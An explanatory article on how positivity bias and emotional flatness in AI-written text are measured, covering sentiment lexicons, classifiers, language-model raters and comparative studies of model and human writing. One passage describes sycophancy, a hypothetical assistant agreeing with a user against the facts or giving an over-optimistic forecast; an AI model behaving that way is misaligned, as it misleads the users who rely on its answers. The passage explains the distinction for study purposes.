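# Positivity bias and emotional flatness in AI-written text: how they are measured and how readers respond

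## What does it mean to call AI writing upbeat or flat?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. People now use systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to write emails, web pages, advertisements, essays and short stories, and to polish their own writing. Readers often describe the result as upbeat, neutral and full of stock inspirational words. This description combines two claims, one about how positive the writing is on average and the other about how much its feeling rises and falls. Both claims compare AI writing with human writing, which is itself less neutral than one might suppose.

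### Valence and arousal

Valence is how positive or negative the feeling expressed in a text is. Arousal is how intense or activated that feeling is, whether positive or negative. Both terms come from psychology, where most researchers in the 1970s treated sadness, anxiety, elation and similar states as six to twelve separate dimensions. Russell (1980), in *A Circumplex Model of Affect*, argued that two were enough, because emotions lie around a circle with pleasure on one axis and arousal on the other. Thirty-six students sorted 28 emotion words into eight categories, and the words fell around the circle in a sensible order. With pure pleasure at 0 degrees and pure arousal at 90, "happy" was at about 8 degrees, "delighted" at 25, "excited" at 49 and "astonished" at 70. Distress lies between arousal and displeasure, depression lies opposite excitement, and contentment is both pleasant and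 calm.

Ordinary words can also be rated for valence and arousal. *Norms of valence, arousal, and dominance for 13,915 English lemmas* (Warriner, Kuperman and Brysbaert, 2013) reports ratings from 1,827 people on nine-point scales. They rated "firefighter" as positive and arousing, "police officer" as negative and arousing, and "librarian" as positive and calm. *NRC VAD Lexicon v2* (Mohammad, 2025) gives "negligent" as an example of a negative and calm word.

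The two dimensions are not quite independent. Warriner and colleagues found that very positive and very negative words are both more arousing than neutral ones, though the correlations are modest (about 0.27 among positive words and −0.29 among negative ones). A writer who avoids strongly positive and negative words will therefore tend to lose some arousal too. But low-arousal text can still express strongly negative feelings, such as quiet grief. "Sad", "gloomy" and "depressed" are all on the low-arousal side of Russell's circle.

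### Average and range

Positivity bias, as a claim about AI, means that AI text has a higher average valence than comparable human text. Emotional flatness means that AI text has a narrower range of feeling, with more neutral passages and fewer intense ones. An invented case shows how the two come apart. A woman closes her bakery and writes four sentences about it:

> The first Saturday we sold out by nine and I danced round the kitchen with flour in my hair. By the second winter I was lying awake doing sums. I cried in the van the day they took the oven away. I still bake the rye loaf for my sister, and I still like doing it.

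An upbeat version might run:

> The first Saturday we sold out by nine and I danced round the kitchen with flour in my hair. Every late night over the accounts made me stronger and prouder. I cried in the van the day they took the oven away. Losing the shop was the best thing that ever happened to me, and I can't wait for what comes next!

And a flat one:

> The bakery sold well on its first Saturday. Costs became a concern in the second winter. A buyer collected the oven when the shop closed. I continue to bake for family.

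Suppose a reader scores each sentence from −3 (very negative) to +3 (very positive). The standard deviation in the last column is roughly how far a typical sentence's score is from the text's average.

| Version | Sentence scores | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | +3, −2, −3, +2 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Upbeat | +3, +3, −3, +3 | +1.5 | 2.6 |
| Flat | +1, −1, −1, +1 | 0 | 1.0 |

The upbeat version raises the average score but keeps the full swing, because it still includes the van. The flat version leaves the average unchanged and removes most of the swing. A text can also be both upbeat and flat. Four mildly cheerful sentences, for example, would score well above zero and vary little.

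The good and bad moments in the bakery example cancel out, but much human writing about failure is simply sad. With only the second and third sentences, the plain version averages −2.5 and the flat one −1. That 1.5-point rise is the same as in the upbeat version, although the flat version contains no cheerful words. Anyone who looked only at averages for unhappy subjects would mistake this flattening for positivity. Comparing averages for happy subjects distinguishes the two, because flattening lowers the average there and a positivity bias does not.

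The average also limits the spread on any scale with end points, as Mestdagh, Pe and colleagues point out in *Sidelining the Mean*. If ratings run from 0 to 100 and average 100, every rating must be 100 and the spread is zero. The largest possible standard deviation is √((U − M)(M − L)), where M is the average and U and L are the upper and lower ends of the scale. On the bakery's scale, an average of 0 allows a standard deviation of up to 3, but an average of 2.5 allows only about 1.7. A very upbeat text will therefore look somewhat flat however it is written. To correct for this, Mestdagh and colleagues propose dividing the observed spread by the largest spread the average permits, which gives 0.85 for the plain version, 1 for the upbeat one and 0.33 for the flat one.

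A text's average valence limits how much its valence can vary, but this matters mainly for short texts scored sentence by sentence. *The Emotion Dynamics of Literary Novels* (Vishnubhotla, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) scored the words in a sliding 500-word window across 28 English novels for valence from 0 to 1, and recorded the average and the standard deviation separately. The novels averaged 0.65, with a standard deviation of 0.053. The largest standard deviation possible at that average is about 0.48, so long stretches of prose stay far below the limit.

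In the same human-written novels, characters' speech was more positive on average than the narration and varied less. Speech averaged 0.67 with a standard deviation of 0.030, while narration averaged 0.63 with a standard deviation of 0.057. Some of the difference in variation probably comes from length, since a book's narration runs to about 58,000 words and even a major character speaks only about 6,500. Even so, a comparison of AI stories with human ones could make one set look more positive and flatter only because it contained more dialogue.

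### More positive than which human text?

In 1969 the psychologists Boucher and Osgood proposed that people everywhere use positive words more often, more diversely and more easily than negative ones. They called this the Pollyanna hypothesis, after the optimistic heroine of a 1913 novel by Eleanor H. Porter. *Sentiment Analysis of Children and Youth Literature* (Jacobs, Herrmann and colleagues, 2020) quotes one of their examples, a seven-year-old who knows both "pretty" and "ugly" but says "pretty" far more often.

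Boucher and Osgood had only small studies to rely on. Dodds, Clark and colleagues (2014), in *Human language reveals a universal positivity bias*, tested the idea on 24 collections of text in ten languages, including books, newspapers, tweets, film subtitles and song lyrics. They paid native speakers to rate the most common words in each collection from 1 (most negative) to 9 (most positive), gathering 50 ratings per word and about five million in all. The median word scored above the neutral 5 in all 24 collections. The spread of scores was among the widest in the English collections and notably narrow in Chinese and Russian books.

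Dodds and colleagues use "positivity bias" to mean a tendency to score above the neutral midpoint of a scale. Critics of AI text make a different claim, that it is more positive than human writing. A score above neutral is therefore not enough to show that an AI text is unusually positive.

The size of the positive lean in human writing varies by source. An earlier study, *Positivity of the English language* (Kloumann, Danforth and colleagues, 2011), counted how many of the 5,000 most common words in each source scored above neutral. The share was 79% for Google Books, 78% for the *New York Times*, 72% for Twitter and 64% for song lyrics. These are shares of the vocabulary, where "the" counts once however often it occurs, so they don't measure how many sentences are cheerful. Dodds and colleagues note that the lean describes language as a whole, and that passages of *Moby Dick* and *Crime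 and Punishment* drop clearly below neutral.

It is less settled whether people also *use* positive words more often, as Boucher and Osgood thought. Kloumann and colleagues found almost no link between how common a word is and how positive it is. Warriner and colleagues found a correlation of 0.18, and suggested that it appeared in their list because the list included rarer words.

English leans calm as well as positive. *Keeping it cool*, a conference abstract by Warriner and Kuperman, reports that across film subtitles, speech, books, tweets and newspapers, 65 to 75% of words rate above neutral for valence, while 75 to 85% rate below neutral for arousal. So neither high valence nor low arousal is by itself a sign that AI wrote a text.

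A baseline for positivity can depend heavily on genre. Jacobs and colleagues scored whole children's books and found that just one of 372 in English leaned negative overall (Beatrix Potter's story of Miss Moppet), compared with 142 of 500 in German. They warn against comparing the two sets directly, since the English books are older and come mostly from nine authors, but a baseline drawn from one set would still differ from a baseline drawn from the other. The date of the texts matters as well. Smithsonian Magazine's *Researchers Find Word Optimism Is Linked to National Misery* describes work arguing that the positivity of language shifts over time.

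Promotional language was already common in grant applications before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts* (Millar, Batalo and Budgell, 2022) examined 901,717 abstracts of projects funded by the US National Institutes of Health and identified 139 adjectives that served mainly to promote the work, such as "novel", "innovative", "transformative" and "impactful". The share of abstracts containing at least one rose from 72% in 1985 to 97% in 2020. (Hype is not quite the same as high valence, since the list also includes "dire" and "devastating", which applicants use to describe the problem they hope to solve.) An AI-written abstract that describes the research as transformative and impactful may therefore be no more upbeat than human-written abstracts, though it would seem much more upbeat than a novel. A fair human baseline has to match the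 AI text at least in genre, subject and period, and preferably in the writer's task.

### Tone, sycophancy and over-optimism

Two other complaints about AI systems, sycophancy and factual over-optimism, sound like complaints about tone, though both problems can occur in any tone. Sycophancy is flattering the user, or agreeing with the user whatever the facts. Factual over-optimism is claiming that things are, or will be, better than the evidence supports. If the baker insists that her shop is doomed and an assistant gloomily agrees, although her accounts are sound, the answer is sycophantic and low in valence. If the assistant says drily that she will break even by June, when she has no chance of doing so, the answer is over-optimistic and flat. An upbeat answer can also be accurate, as "Wonderful news, the bank has approved your loan!" is if the bank has approved the loan.

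Sycophancy, over-optimism and upbeat tone often occur together, and praise of a user's draft will usually raise the valence of a reply, but each needs a different test. Testing for sycophancy means changing the user's stated opinion and seeing whether the answer follows it. Testing for over-optimism means comparing the answer with the facts. Tone can be judged by comparing the answer with another wording of the same content, as with the three bakeries.

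A text's valence, however cheerful, is not evidence that the model that wrote it feels anything. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked models to rate how winning or losing small sums of money would feel, and noted that the ratings are not evidence of feeling either.

### From base model to assistant

The AI programs that most people use are assistants, which developers build in stages. They first train a base model on an enormous quantity of text to predict what comes next. A base model continues whatever it receives in roughly the same manner, so the opening of a bitter letter tends to produce more bitterness. Everything after that is post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on example requests paired with good answers to make similar answers more likely. In preference tuning, people or another model compare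 several answers to the same request and choose the better one, and developers shift the model towards the preferred kind of answer. They may do this directly, or they may first train a reward model to predict the choices. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers that are then scored, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The score can come from a reward model, in which case preference tuning and reinforcement learning are parts of one procedure, or from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code runs. Developers mix and repeat these stages in different ways. A tendency towards warm or cautious answers could come from any of these stages or from the text that the base model learned from, so comparing a base model with the assistant built on it helps researchers trace the source of a tone.

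## How is the emotional tone of a text measured?

An imagined reader supplied the scores for the three bakery texts. Real readers can rate texts in the same way, but studies of AI writing often cover thousands of documents, so most researchers use sentiment analysis, which automatically scores valence (how positive a text or sentence is). They can use word lists, classifiers trained on labelled examples, or language models prompted for a rating. To measure flatness, they look at how the scores vary.

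### Word lists

The simplest lists only sort words into categories. LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), a program psychologists have used for decades, counts how many of a text's words fall into each category. *VADER* (Hutto and Gilbert, 2014) describes a version of LIWC with 406 words for positive emotion, such as "love" and "nice", and 499 for negative emotion, such as "hurt" and "ugly". LIWC gives "The food here is exceptional" and "The food here is okay" the same score because each contains one positive word. It therefore shows how often a writer uses emotional words, but it would miss a change from strong words to mild ones.

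VADER, Hutto and Gilbert's lexicon, records how strongly positive or negative each word is. Ten people rated each of more than 9,000 candidate words, slang terms and emoticons from −4 to +4. Hutto and Gilbert kept the roughly 7,500 whose average rating was not zero and on which the raters broadly agreed. "Okay" scores 0.9, "good" 1.9, "great" 3.1 and "horrible" −2.5.

VADER then adjusts each word's score for its surroundings. Hutto, Klein and colleagues, in *Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader*, give the exact amounts. "Very" strengthens the next word by 0.293 and "slightly" weakens it by the same amount. Capitals add 0.733 if the rest of the text is in lower case. "Not" multiplies a score by −0.74, so "not good" comes to −1.4, a little milder than "good" is positive. Words before a "but" count half, and words after it count one and a half times. Each exclamation mark, up to four, strengthens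 the total by 0.292. The program adds everything up to get a sum, s, and squeezes it into the range from −1 to +1:

compound = s / √(s² + 15)

One of Hutto and Gilbert's examples is "The food here is great, but the service is horrible". "Great" contributes 3.1 × 0.5 = 1.55 and "horrible" contributes −2.5 × 1.5 = −3.75. The sum is −2.2 and the compound score is −0.49.

Because the formula starts from a sum, the score depends on the text's length. Suppose a 100-word answer contains enough mild praise to make s equal 4. Its compound score is 4/√31, or 0.72. A 200-word answer with praise at the same rate has an s of 8 and scores 8/√79, or 0.90, although it is no more positive word for word. Mild criticism adds up in the same way, so long texts tend to score near +1 or −1. Many researchers therefore split a text into sentences, score each one and average the results, as *Introducing AI to an Online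 Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) does with petitions.

labMT avoids the problem by using an average from the start. Dodds, Harris and colleagues (2011), in *Temporal patterns of happiness and information in a global social network*, built it to track the mood of Twitter. They merged the 5,000 most common words from each of four sources (Twitter, Google Books, song lyrics and the *New York Times*) into a list of 10,222, and collected 50 ratings per word of how it made people feel, from 1 to 9. The score of a text is

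h_avg = Σ h(w) f(w) / Σ f(w)

where h(w) is the rating of a word and f(w) is the number of times it occurs. Words that are not on the list drop out.

In the phrase "the laughter of the reunion, the food of the funeral", the labMT ratings are 8.50 for "laughter", 7.44 for "food", 6.96 for "reunion", 2.10 for "funeral", 4.98 for "the" and 4.94 for "of". The average over all ten words is 5.48, and repeating the phrase would not change it. But six of the ten words are "the" or "of", and common words like these pull every text towards 5. Dodds and colleagues therefore leave out words rated between 4 and 6, which raises the phrase's score to 6.25. labMT scores from two studies are comparable only if both studies left out the same words.

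### Finding the words behind a score

An average can rise because a writer adds cheerful words or because the writer drops gloomy ones. As the bakery example showed, flattening a sad text has the second effect. A word shift graph separates the two. Gallagher, Frank and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized Word Shift Graphs*, break the difference between two texts into one contribution per word:

contribution = (p₂ − p₁) × (h − h_ref)

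Here p₁ and p₂ are the word's share of all words in the first and second text, h is its rating and h_ref is a reference point, usually the neutral 5. Suppose people write "hate" (2.34) four times per thousand words and a model writes it once. The contribution is −0.003 × −2.66, or about +0.008. If the model also writes "laughter" three times per thousand words and people write it once, that adds 0.002 × 3.5, or +0.007. The drop in "hate" therefore raises the score slightly more than the increase in "laughter". The graph shows these contributions as bars, with the largest at the top. Bars to the right raise the second text's score and bars to the left lower it. Colours show whether each word is positive or negative and whether it became more or less common.

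Prama, Danforth and Dodds (2025), in *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings*, used this method to compare answers from Bangladeshis with answers from seven language models playing Bangladeshi characters. The questions covered politics, religion and gender in Bangladesh. The models' answers averaged 5.99 on labMT and the people's averaged 5.60. The graph showed that the gap came from the models using more positive words, such as "harmony", "support" and "liberation", and fewer negative ones, such as "violence", "corruption" and "failure". But many of the questions were about history, including Bangladesh's Liberation War, so "liberation" may often have been part of the war's name rather than a sign of positive tone.

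Gallagher and colleagues found the same kind of error in *Moby Dick*. The first half of the novel scores 0.09 points happier than the second on labMT. But "cried" in the book often just means "said", and about a third of the uses of "coffin" are the surname Coffin. Without "cry", "cried" and "coffin", the difference falls to 0.07. In tweets from city parks, "park", "beach" and "zoo" raised the score, although people mostly used them to say where they were. The average scores alone would not have revealed these problems.

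### Trained classifiers

A classifier learns from examples that people have labelled. Developers usually fine-tune an existing language model, such as BERT or RoBERTa, on sentences marked positive, negative or neutral. The classifier then produces a probability for each label when given a new sentence, and researchers generally take the most probable one. Unlike a word list, a classifier can use the whole sentence, so it could learn, for instance, that "catch" is negative in a sentence about a contract but not in one about fishing. However, nobody can see directly why it assigned a label, and it may do badly on text unlike its training examples.

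That mismatch is common in studies of AI writing. HC3, one of the first large comparisons, pairs human and ChatGPT answers to the same questions. Ha and O'Donoghue point out in *Comparing Human and Machine Generated Text for Sentiment* that HC3's creators measured sentiment with a version of RoBERTa tuned on tweets. ChatGPT's answers are about 240 words long and include medical and financial advice. A classifier tuned on tweets may judge neutrality differently than a reader of medical advice would.

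Emotion classifiers use finer labels. Many rely on the dataset described in *GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020), which contains about 58,000 Reddit comments, each 3 to 30 words long, counting punctuation marks as words. Three or five people read each comment and chose from 27 emotions or "neutral". *ISBC* (2026) lists the usual grouping, in which 12 of the emotions are positive, 11 are negative, and confusion, curiosity, realisation and surprise are ambiguous.

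Demszky and colleagues told raters to choose "neutral" whenever they were not certain of an emotion, so the label covers both comments with no feeling in them and comments whose feeling is hard to name. "By the second winter I was lying awake doing sums" expresses worry without naming it, and a classifier trained on these labels might well label it neutral. Demszky and colleagues also left out forums where more than 30% of comments seemed neutral, so the share of neutral comments in the dataset doesn't show how common they are in ordinary writing. A finding that 60% of an AI story is neutral is hard to interpret until the same classifier has scored comparable human stories.

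The classifier that Demszky and colleagues trained reached an average F1 of 0.46 across all the labels. (F1 combines the share of a classifier's labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and 1 is perfect.) The score rose to 0.64 when they merged the labels into six basic emotions and 0.69 when they kept only the broad sentiment groups. The score across all the labels was low partly because some emotions are rare. Admiration was 30 times as common as grief, and grief was also among the emotions on which raters agreed least. Results for broad groups therefore deserve more trust than claims about a single emotion, such as that AI text contains less grief.

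A classifier can be adapted to the writing it will score. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, adapted one to fiction and compared its labels with human labels by broad family of emotion. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.68, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The classifier missed some intense emotion, but about equally in human and AI stories. Such errors make a real difference between the two groups look smaller. It is more dangerous when errors fall mainly in one group, because they can make a difference appear where none exists.

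### Language models as raters

Researchers can also ask a language model how positive a text is. This method requires no labelled examples, and the model can use context that a word list ignores, but its answer depends on how the question is asked.

Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, to judge 213 news headlines that people had already rated. On a scale from 1 to 6, the models placed 39.9% of the headlines in the positive half. The figure fell to 24.6% when the models had to choose between positive and negative by answering with the arbitrary letters K and L, and to 23.2% when they had to answer yes or no to whether a headline was positive.

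When the models were asked whether a headline was *negative*, the share they judged positive rose to 59.3%. The models tended to answer "no" as well as to give negative verdicts, and a "no" to this question counted as positive. For the same headlines and models, the share judged positive could therefore be anywhere from 23% to 59%, depending on the question.

The models did better with ratings on the scale. Their ratings correlated with people's at 0.62 or more for every model, and Lu and colleagues found no consistent bias in either direction. Newer models may behave differently, and these models were also answering as survey respondents with assigned backgrounds. Still, researchers who use a model as a rater should ask for a score on a scale and check a sample against human readers' ratings. If they have to use yes-or-no questions, they should ask them in both directions.

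### Measuring flatness

Once every sentence has a score, researchers can measure flatness within a text. Here are two texts of four sentences each, scored from −1 to +1:

| | Varied text | Even text |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence scores | −0.8, −0.2, 0.4, 1.0 | 0.0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 |
| Average | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Standard deviation | 0.67 | 0.07 |
| Neutral sentences, if neutral means within 0.05 of zero | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
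| Neutral sentences, if neutral means within 0.5 of zero | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

As with the plain and flat bakery texts, the averages match but the standard deviations differ. The share of neutral sentences also differs, though it depends heavily on where the researcher sets the cutoff for neutral.

Neither statistic is enough by itself. If every sentence in an angry letter scores −0.9, the standard deviation is zero, but the letter has no neutral sentences and few readers would call it flat. Measuring arousal would distinguish such a letter from flat text, but neither VADER nor labMT measures it. Researchers can estimate arousal by averaging word ratings such as those that Warriner and colleagues collected, or by counting how often an emotion classifier finds intense states. Li and colleagues used the second method, tracking conflict and surprise alongside neutral sentences.

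Researchers measure spread *across* texts separately, by giving each text a single score and calculating the standard deviation of those scores. A hundred stories might each swing from despair to joy and still have the same average score. Each would be lively to read, but someone who read ten would notice the sameness. Conversely, if some texts were uniformly glum and others uniformly cheerful, the spread would be wide across texts but small within each one.

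Text length can distort this comparison. If sentence scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 and vary independently, the averages of five-sentence texts have a standard deviation of about 0.22, and those of twenty-sentence texts about 0.11. Longer AI texts would then look more alike than shorter human ones even if their sentences were just as varied. Scoring whole texts with VADER tends to have the opposite effect, because it pushes long texts towards the ends of the scale. A sound comparison uses texts of similar length or corrects for length statistically.

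### When the instruments disagree

Ha and O'Donoghue ran VADER and TextBlob, another popular program, on the same human and ChatGPT answers from HC3. TextBlob's usual scorer, which comes from the Pattern toolkit, relies mainly on adjectives and averages the word scores, whereas VADER adds them. The table gives average sentiment on a scale from −1 to +1, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Subject | Average words (human, AI) | VADER, human | VADER, AI | TextBlob, human | TextBlob, AI |
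|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 82, 196 | 0.34 (0.60) | 0.08 (0.79) | 0.14 (0.46) | 0.12 (0.53) |
| Finance | 176, 233 | 0.46 (0.57) | 0.74 (0.45) | 0.10 (0.44) | 0.12 (0.45) |
| Open questions | 31, 356 | 0.11 (0.40) | 0.38 (0.55) | 0.05 (0.23) | 0.09 (0.41) |
| Computer science | 193, 183 | 0.49 (0.54) | 0.67 (0.47) | 0.05 (0.40) | 0.07 (0.45) |

Ha and O'Donoghue conclude that VADER and TextBlob agree poorly. On average, both programs rate AI answers as less positive in medicine and more positive in the other three subjects, but the size of the gap differs. In finance, it is 0.28 by VADER and 0.02 by TextBlob.

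VADER and TextBlob give opposite results on whether ChatGPT's answers about finance and computer science are emotionally flatter than people's. VADER's scores vary less across ChatGPT's answers than across people's, while TextBlob's vary slightly more.

Some of VADER's results probably reflect length, since Ha and O'Donoghue scored each answer whole. ChatGPT's answers to the open questions were more than eleven times as long as the human ones. In medicine they were more than twice as long, and their scores crowded towards both extremes, as the formula would lead one to expect. The computer science answers are the best test, because people and ChatGPT wrote almost the same amount. VADER still puts ChatGPT 0.18 higher there, so length cannot account for everything. (The paper's significance tests are less helpful. It prints an identical test statistic for three of the four subjects, which is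 probably a copying error.)

Even studies that use the same program may define "neutral" differently. Hutto and Gilbert counted a text as neutral if its VADER compound score was between −0.05 and +0.05. vaderSentiment's online documentation, *About the Scoring*, gives −0.5 and +0.5 as typical limits. "The food here is good" scores 0.44, so it is positive under the first rule and neutral under the second. With the wider limits, one "great" is enough to make a sentence positive, but one "good" is not. A shift from strong to mild praise would therefore increase the number of neutral sentences under the wide limits but might not under the narrow ones.

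VADER also reports what proportion of each sentence is positive, negative and neutral. For example, it scores "The food here is good" as 58% neutral, because four of its five words carry no score. The petition study averages proportions of this kind, so its figures for neutrality can't be compared with those of a study that counts neutral sentences.

All the word lists handle irony and context poorly. VADER includes a few fixed idioms, such as "yeah right" at −2, but it would score "Oh great, the oven again" at +0.62. It checks for negation only in the three words before a scored word, which Hutto and Gilbert estimate is enough in nearly 90% of cases. The published code gets their own example of a negated sentence wrong, "The food here isn't really all that great". Because "isn't" is four words before "great", the code misses it, adds a little for "really" and scores the sentence at about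 +0.66.

Such mistakes may not be equally common in human and AI writing, which would skew comparisons between the two. If human writing is more ironic, a word list will overstate how positive it is and hide part of any positivity bias in the AI text. Slang can similarly distort measures of flatness. Hutto and Gilbert found that several older lexicons, including LIWC, wrongly marked many tweets as neutral, apparently because they lacked the slang and emoticons that expressed the feeling. Such a lexicon would make informal human writing look flat compared with a model's standard English.

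VADER sorted tweets into positive, negative and neutral with an F1 of 0.96, compared with 0.84 for individual human raters. It was built for this kind of text, so it may not do as well on essays or short stories. *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (2025), a survey of earlier research, reports that studies consistently found AI text more neutral than human text, but their results differed on whether it was more positive or more negative. The choice of measurement tool may help explain this pattern.

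### Three study designs

Even with a perfect instrument, researchers would need to choose the right texts to compare. The most direct design gives people and models the same task. HC3, for example, has answers from both to more than 24,000 questions. This design can show how a model's writing differs from that of a particular group of people on a particular request. It can't show that the difference would hold with another prompt, because a model that writes cheerfully by default may write bitterly when asked to.

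The people and the models also have to be given the same task. Dunlap and McCoy (2026), in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, compared interview transcripts and a set of tweets with model-written versions. Average sentence scores on VADER were 0.135 for the people and 0.146, 0.160 and 0.260 for three models. But the interviewees were answering an interviewer, while the models were told to write one continuous life story of 4,000 to 5,000 words. Life stories may be more upbeat than interviews. Sentences in two of the models' interviews were also longer, at about 68 and 73 characters compared with 60 for the people, so VADER had more words to add up.

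Li and colleagues match the human and AI writing tasks more closely. They give a model the first 40, 60, 80 or 90% of a published story and compare its continuation with the author's own. Both continuations start from the same characters, situation and mood. But only the author knew where the story was going, so some difference in shape would be unsurprising.

In a second design, a model rewrites human texts. Each original is the baseline for its rewrite, and the subject, the writer and most of the content stay the same, so if the new version is more cheerful, the rewriting made it so. This is the strongest design for studying what happens when people use AI to polish their work, but it reveals little about what a model writes from scratch. A human editor asked to make an angry letter more professional would probably calm it down too, so researchers also need a group of human editors with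 the same instructions to tell how much of the change is specific to AI.

The third design uses AI text already in circulation, so it captures what readers see, including the effects of people's prompts and edits. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) examined more than 5 million web pages and estimated that the share containing AI-generated text rose from almost nothing before 2022 to nearly 25% by August 2026. AI text was much more common on .com sites than on .gov and .edu sites. Commercial pages were presumably written to sound upbeat long before AI, so without a matched human baseline, comparing AI pages with human pages would partly mean comparing advertising with government information.

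Researchers comparing the tone of AI and human web pages also have to decide which pages AI wrote, and AI detectors make mistakes. Suppose 5% of pages are AI-written, and a detector catches 90% of those but also flags 2% of human pages. Out of 1,000 pages, it will flag 45 AI pages and 19 human ones, so about 30% of the flagged pages are human. A true sentiment gap of 0.20 would then appear as about 0.14. The web study corrects for both kinds of error when it estimates how common AI text is. This fixes the total but doesn't show which pages were misclassified, so a comparison of tone needs its own correction. The comparison can also be circular, because a detector that has learned to treat bland or cheerful wording as a sign of AI will flag bland or cheerful pages whatever AI text is really like.

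The petition study compares petitions from before and after the website introduced an AI writing tool, so it doesn't rely on detectors. Average positive sentiment rose modestly and neutral sentiment fell. The comparison covers everyone who could have used the tool, including people who ignored it, which probably makes the effect look smaller than it was for those who used it. As with any before-and-after comparison, other things also change over time, such as what people are petitioning about. Data from a similar website that did not introduce a tool would help to separate those changes from the tool's effect.

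## Is text written by AI more positive than text written by people?

In most comparisons of newly written text, text by language models scores as more positive than text by people. The gap ranges from almost nothing to a factor of two, and a few studies find no gap or the reverse. The result depends largely on what the model was writing, which model was used, and how positive the human writing in the baseline was.

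### Chats and forum threads

Bian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, had eight models each simulate group chats by playing every member of a group of two to eight people. Each member had a short biography and wrote two or three sentences at a time on a topic such as whether national security requires government surveillance. The models produced 4,000 of these chats, plus 400 with groups of up to 32. The human baseline was about 320,000 messages by paid crowd workers, taken from two research collections. In PersonaChat, strangers get to know each other in character, and in TopicalChat, they discuss facts and news articles.

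Seven of the eight models scored higher on VADER than both sets of human messages. The exception was o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI (one trained to work through a problem at length before answering). It scored higher than the human messages in PersonaChat, but did not differ significantly from those in TopicalChat (p = 0.971). DeepSeek's reasoning model was also less positive than the six non-reasoning models.

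Some of the gap may come from message length, since Bian and colleagues don't describe correcting for it. VADER adds up word scores, so the models' messages would tend to score higher if they were longer than the crowd workers'. But strangers paid to make conversation are probably politer than people arguing online, so the gap would be larger against ordinary internet chat.

By LIWC's counts, people used more emotional words than the models did, and also more negation and disagreement, so the models' higher scores did not come from more emotional writing. With Llama 3.1, the only model that Bian and colleagues tried in very large groups, messages became steadily more positive as groups grew beyond five agents. They suggest that the agents may reinforce one another's politeness.

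In *AI-human hybrid conversations*, Chakraborty, You and Banerjee (2026) tested a more recent model, GPT-5.2, on 120 old Reddit threads about entertainment, gaming, technology and relationships. In each run, the model read the original post and up to 25 human comments, then added 15 comments, one at a time. The researchers compared the resulting 21,600 comments with the 48,315 people had written in the same threads before chatbots became common.

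GPT-5.2's comments were more positive than people's and much less toxic. This was true even when the model was given a persona with an age, a gender, a description of a writing style and five real comments by Reddit users who wrote that way. The styles included emotional venting and short reactions with a lot of swearing. Subject matter is an unlikely explanation for the difference, because the model and the people were responding to the same posts.

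### Playing a character

Models also tend to be more positive than people when they answer surveys in place of people. In the Bangladeshi study described earlier, the models' answers averaged 5.99 on labMT, compared with 5.60 for people's answers. Prama and colleagues left out words rated between 4 and 6, which made the gap wider than it would be if all words were included.

One of their examples suggests where part of the positivity comes from. They asked who the father of the nation was and who declared Bangladesh's independence in 1971. A human supporter of the Bangladesh Nationalist Party accused the rival Awami League of "a deliberate distortion of history" and described the country at the time as "leaderless and confused". GPT-5, playing a supporter of the same party, wrote that the title of father of the nation "should not be monopolized" and credited "a collective effort of millions".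 GPT-5 chose softer words and also dropped most of the partisan argument. A sentiment score can't distinguish a milder opinion from milder wording of the same opinion.

Dunlap and McCoy asked three models to write life stories and tweets in African-American Vernacular English, and found a much smaller gap for two of them. In the sentence averages given earlier, Gemma 2 scored only 0.011 above people and Llama 3 only 0.025 above. GPT-4o-mini (labeled GPT-4o in the paper's results) averaged 0.260, against 0.135 for people, and wrote almost 20% more clearly positive sentences than people did.

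Long sentences can raise VADER scores, but they don't explain why GPT-4o-mini stands out. Across its interviews and tweets together, its sentences averaged about 56 characters, while Llama's averaged about 60 and scored far lower. (This assumes that one of the paper's counts, given in words, is really in characters. Otherwise GPT-4o-mini's interview sentences would average 92 words.)

The models' text scored as at least as positive as people's, even though the life stories often focused on poverty, gangs and absent fathers, which Dunlap and McCoy criticise as stereotypes. The stories also often described mentoring, activism or pride in the community, which may have offset the hardship. The models generally wrote fewer neutral sentences than people, as well as fewer negative ones, so their text was not flatter by that measure.

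### Inventing phrases

Dinu, Florescu and Resceanu (2026), in *Making Sense of “Cozy Chaos”*, compared 24 models with 24 students on eight tests of linguistic creativity, such as inventing words and completing phrases. Each model and each student gave 48 short answers. For "a sea of", the models' answers included "endless serenity", while the students' included "broken hearts" and "never ending troubles". For people who demand to speak to the manager, one model's answer was "customer service gladiators supreme" and one student's was "angry mums".

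The models scored 2,286.88 on LIWC's measure of emotional tone, and the students scored 1,169.42. The scale normally runs from 0 to 100, so these are probably totals over each participant's 48 answers, which would mean averages of about 48 and 24 per answer. Dinu and colleagues also used a trained classifier to rank all 48 participants. Twelve of the 15 most positive were models, and 12 of the 15 most negative were students.

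This large gap comes from a narrow comparison. The students were humanities undergraduates aged 19 to 25, writing in a second language, and many of them used irony when asked to be creative. The answers were also only a few words long, so a single word could determine an answer's score.

A simpler word-association task produced the opposite result. *The truth is no diaper* (2025) compares the words that people and models associated with emotional cue words, scoring each reply from 0 (extremely negative) to 1 (extremely positive). People's replies averaged 0.73 after positive cues and 0.37 after negative ones. Llama and Claude were more positive than people after positive cues, and every model tested was more negative than people after negative cues. Models evidently don't avoid gloomy words when the task clearly calls for them. Single-word associations are very different from prose, but the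 result is evidence against the idea that models are more positive whatever the prompt.

### A social network of AI agents

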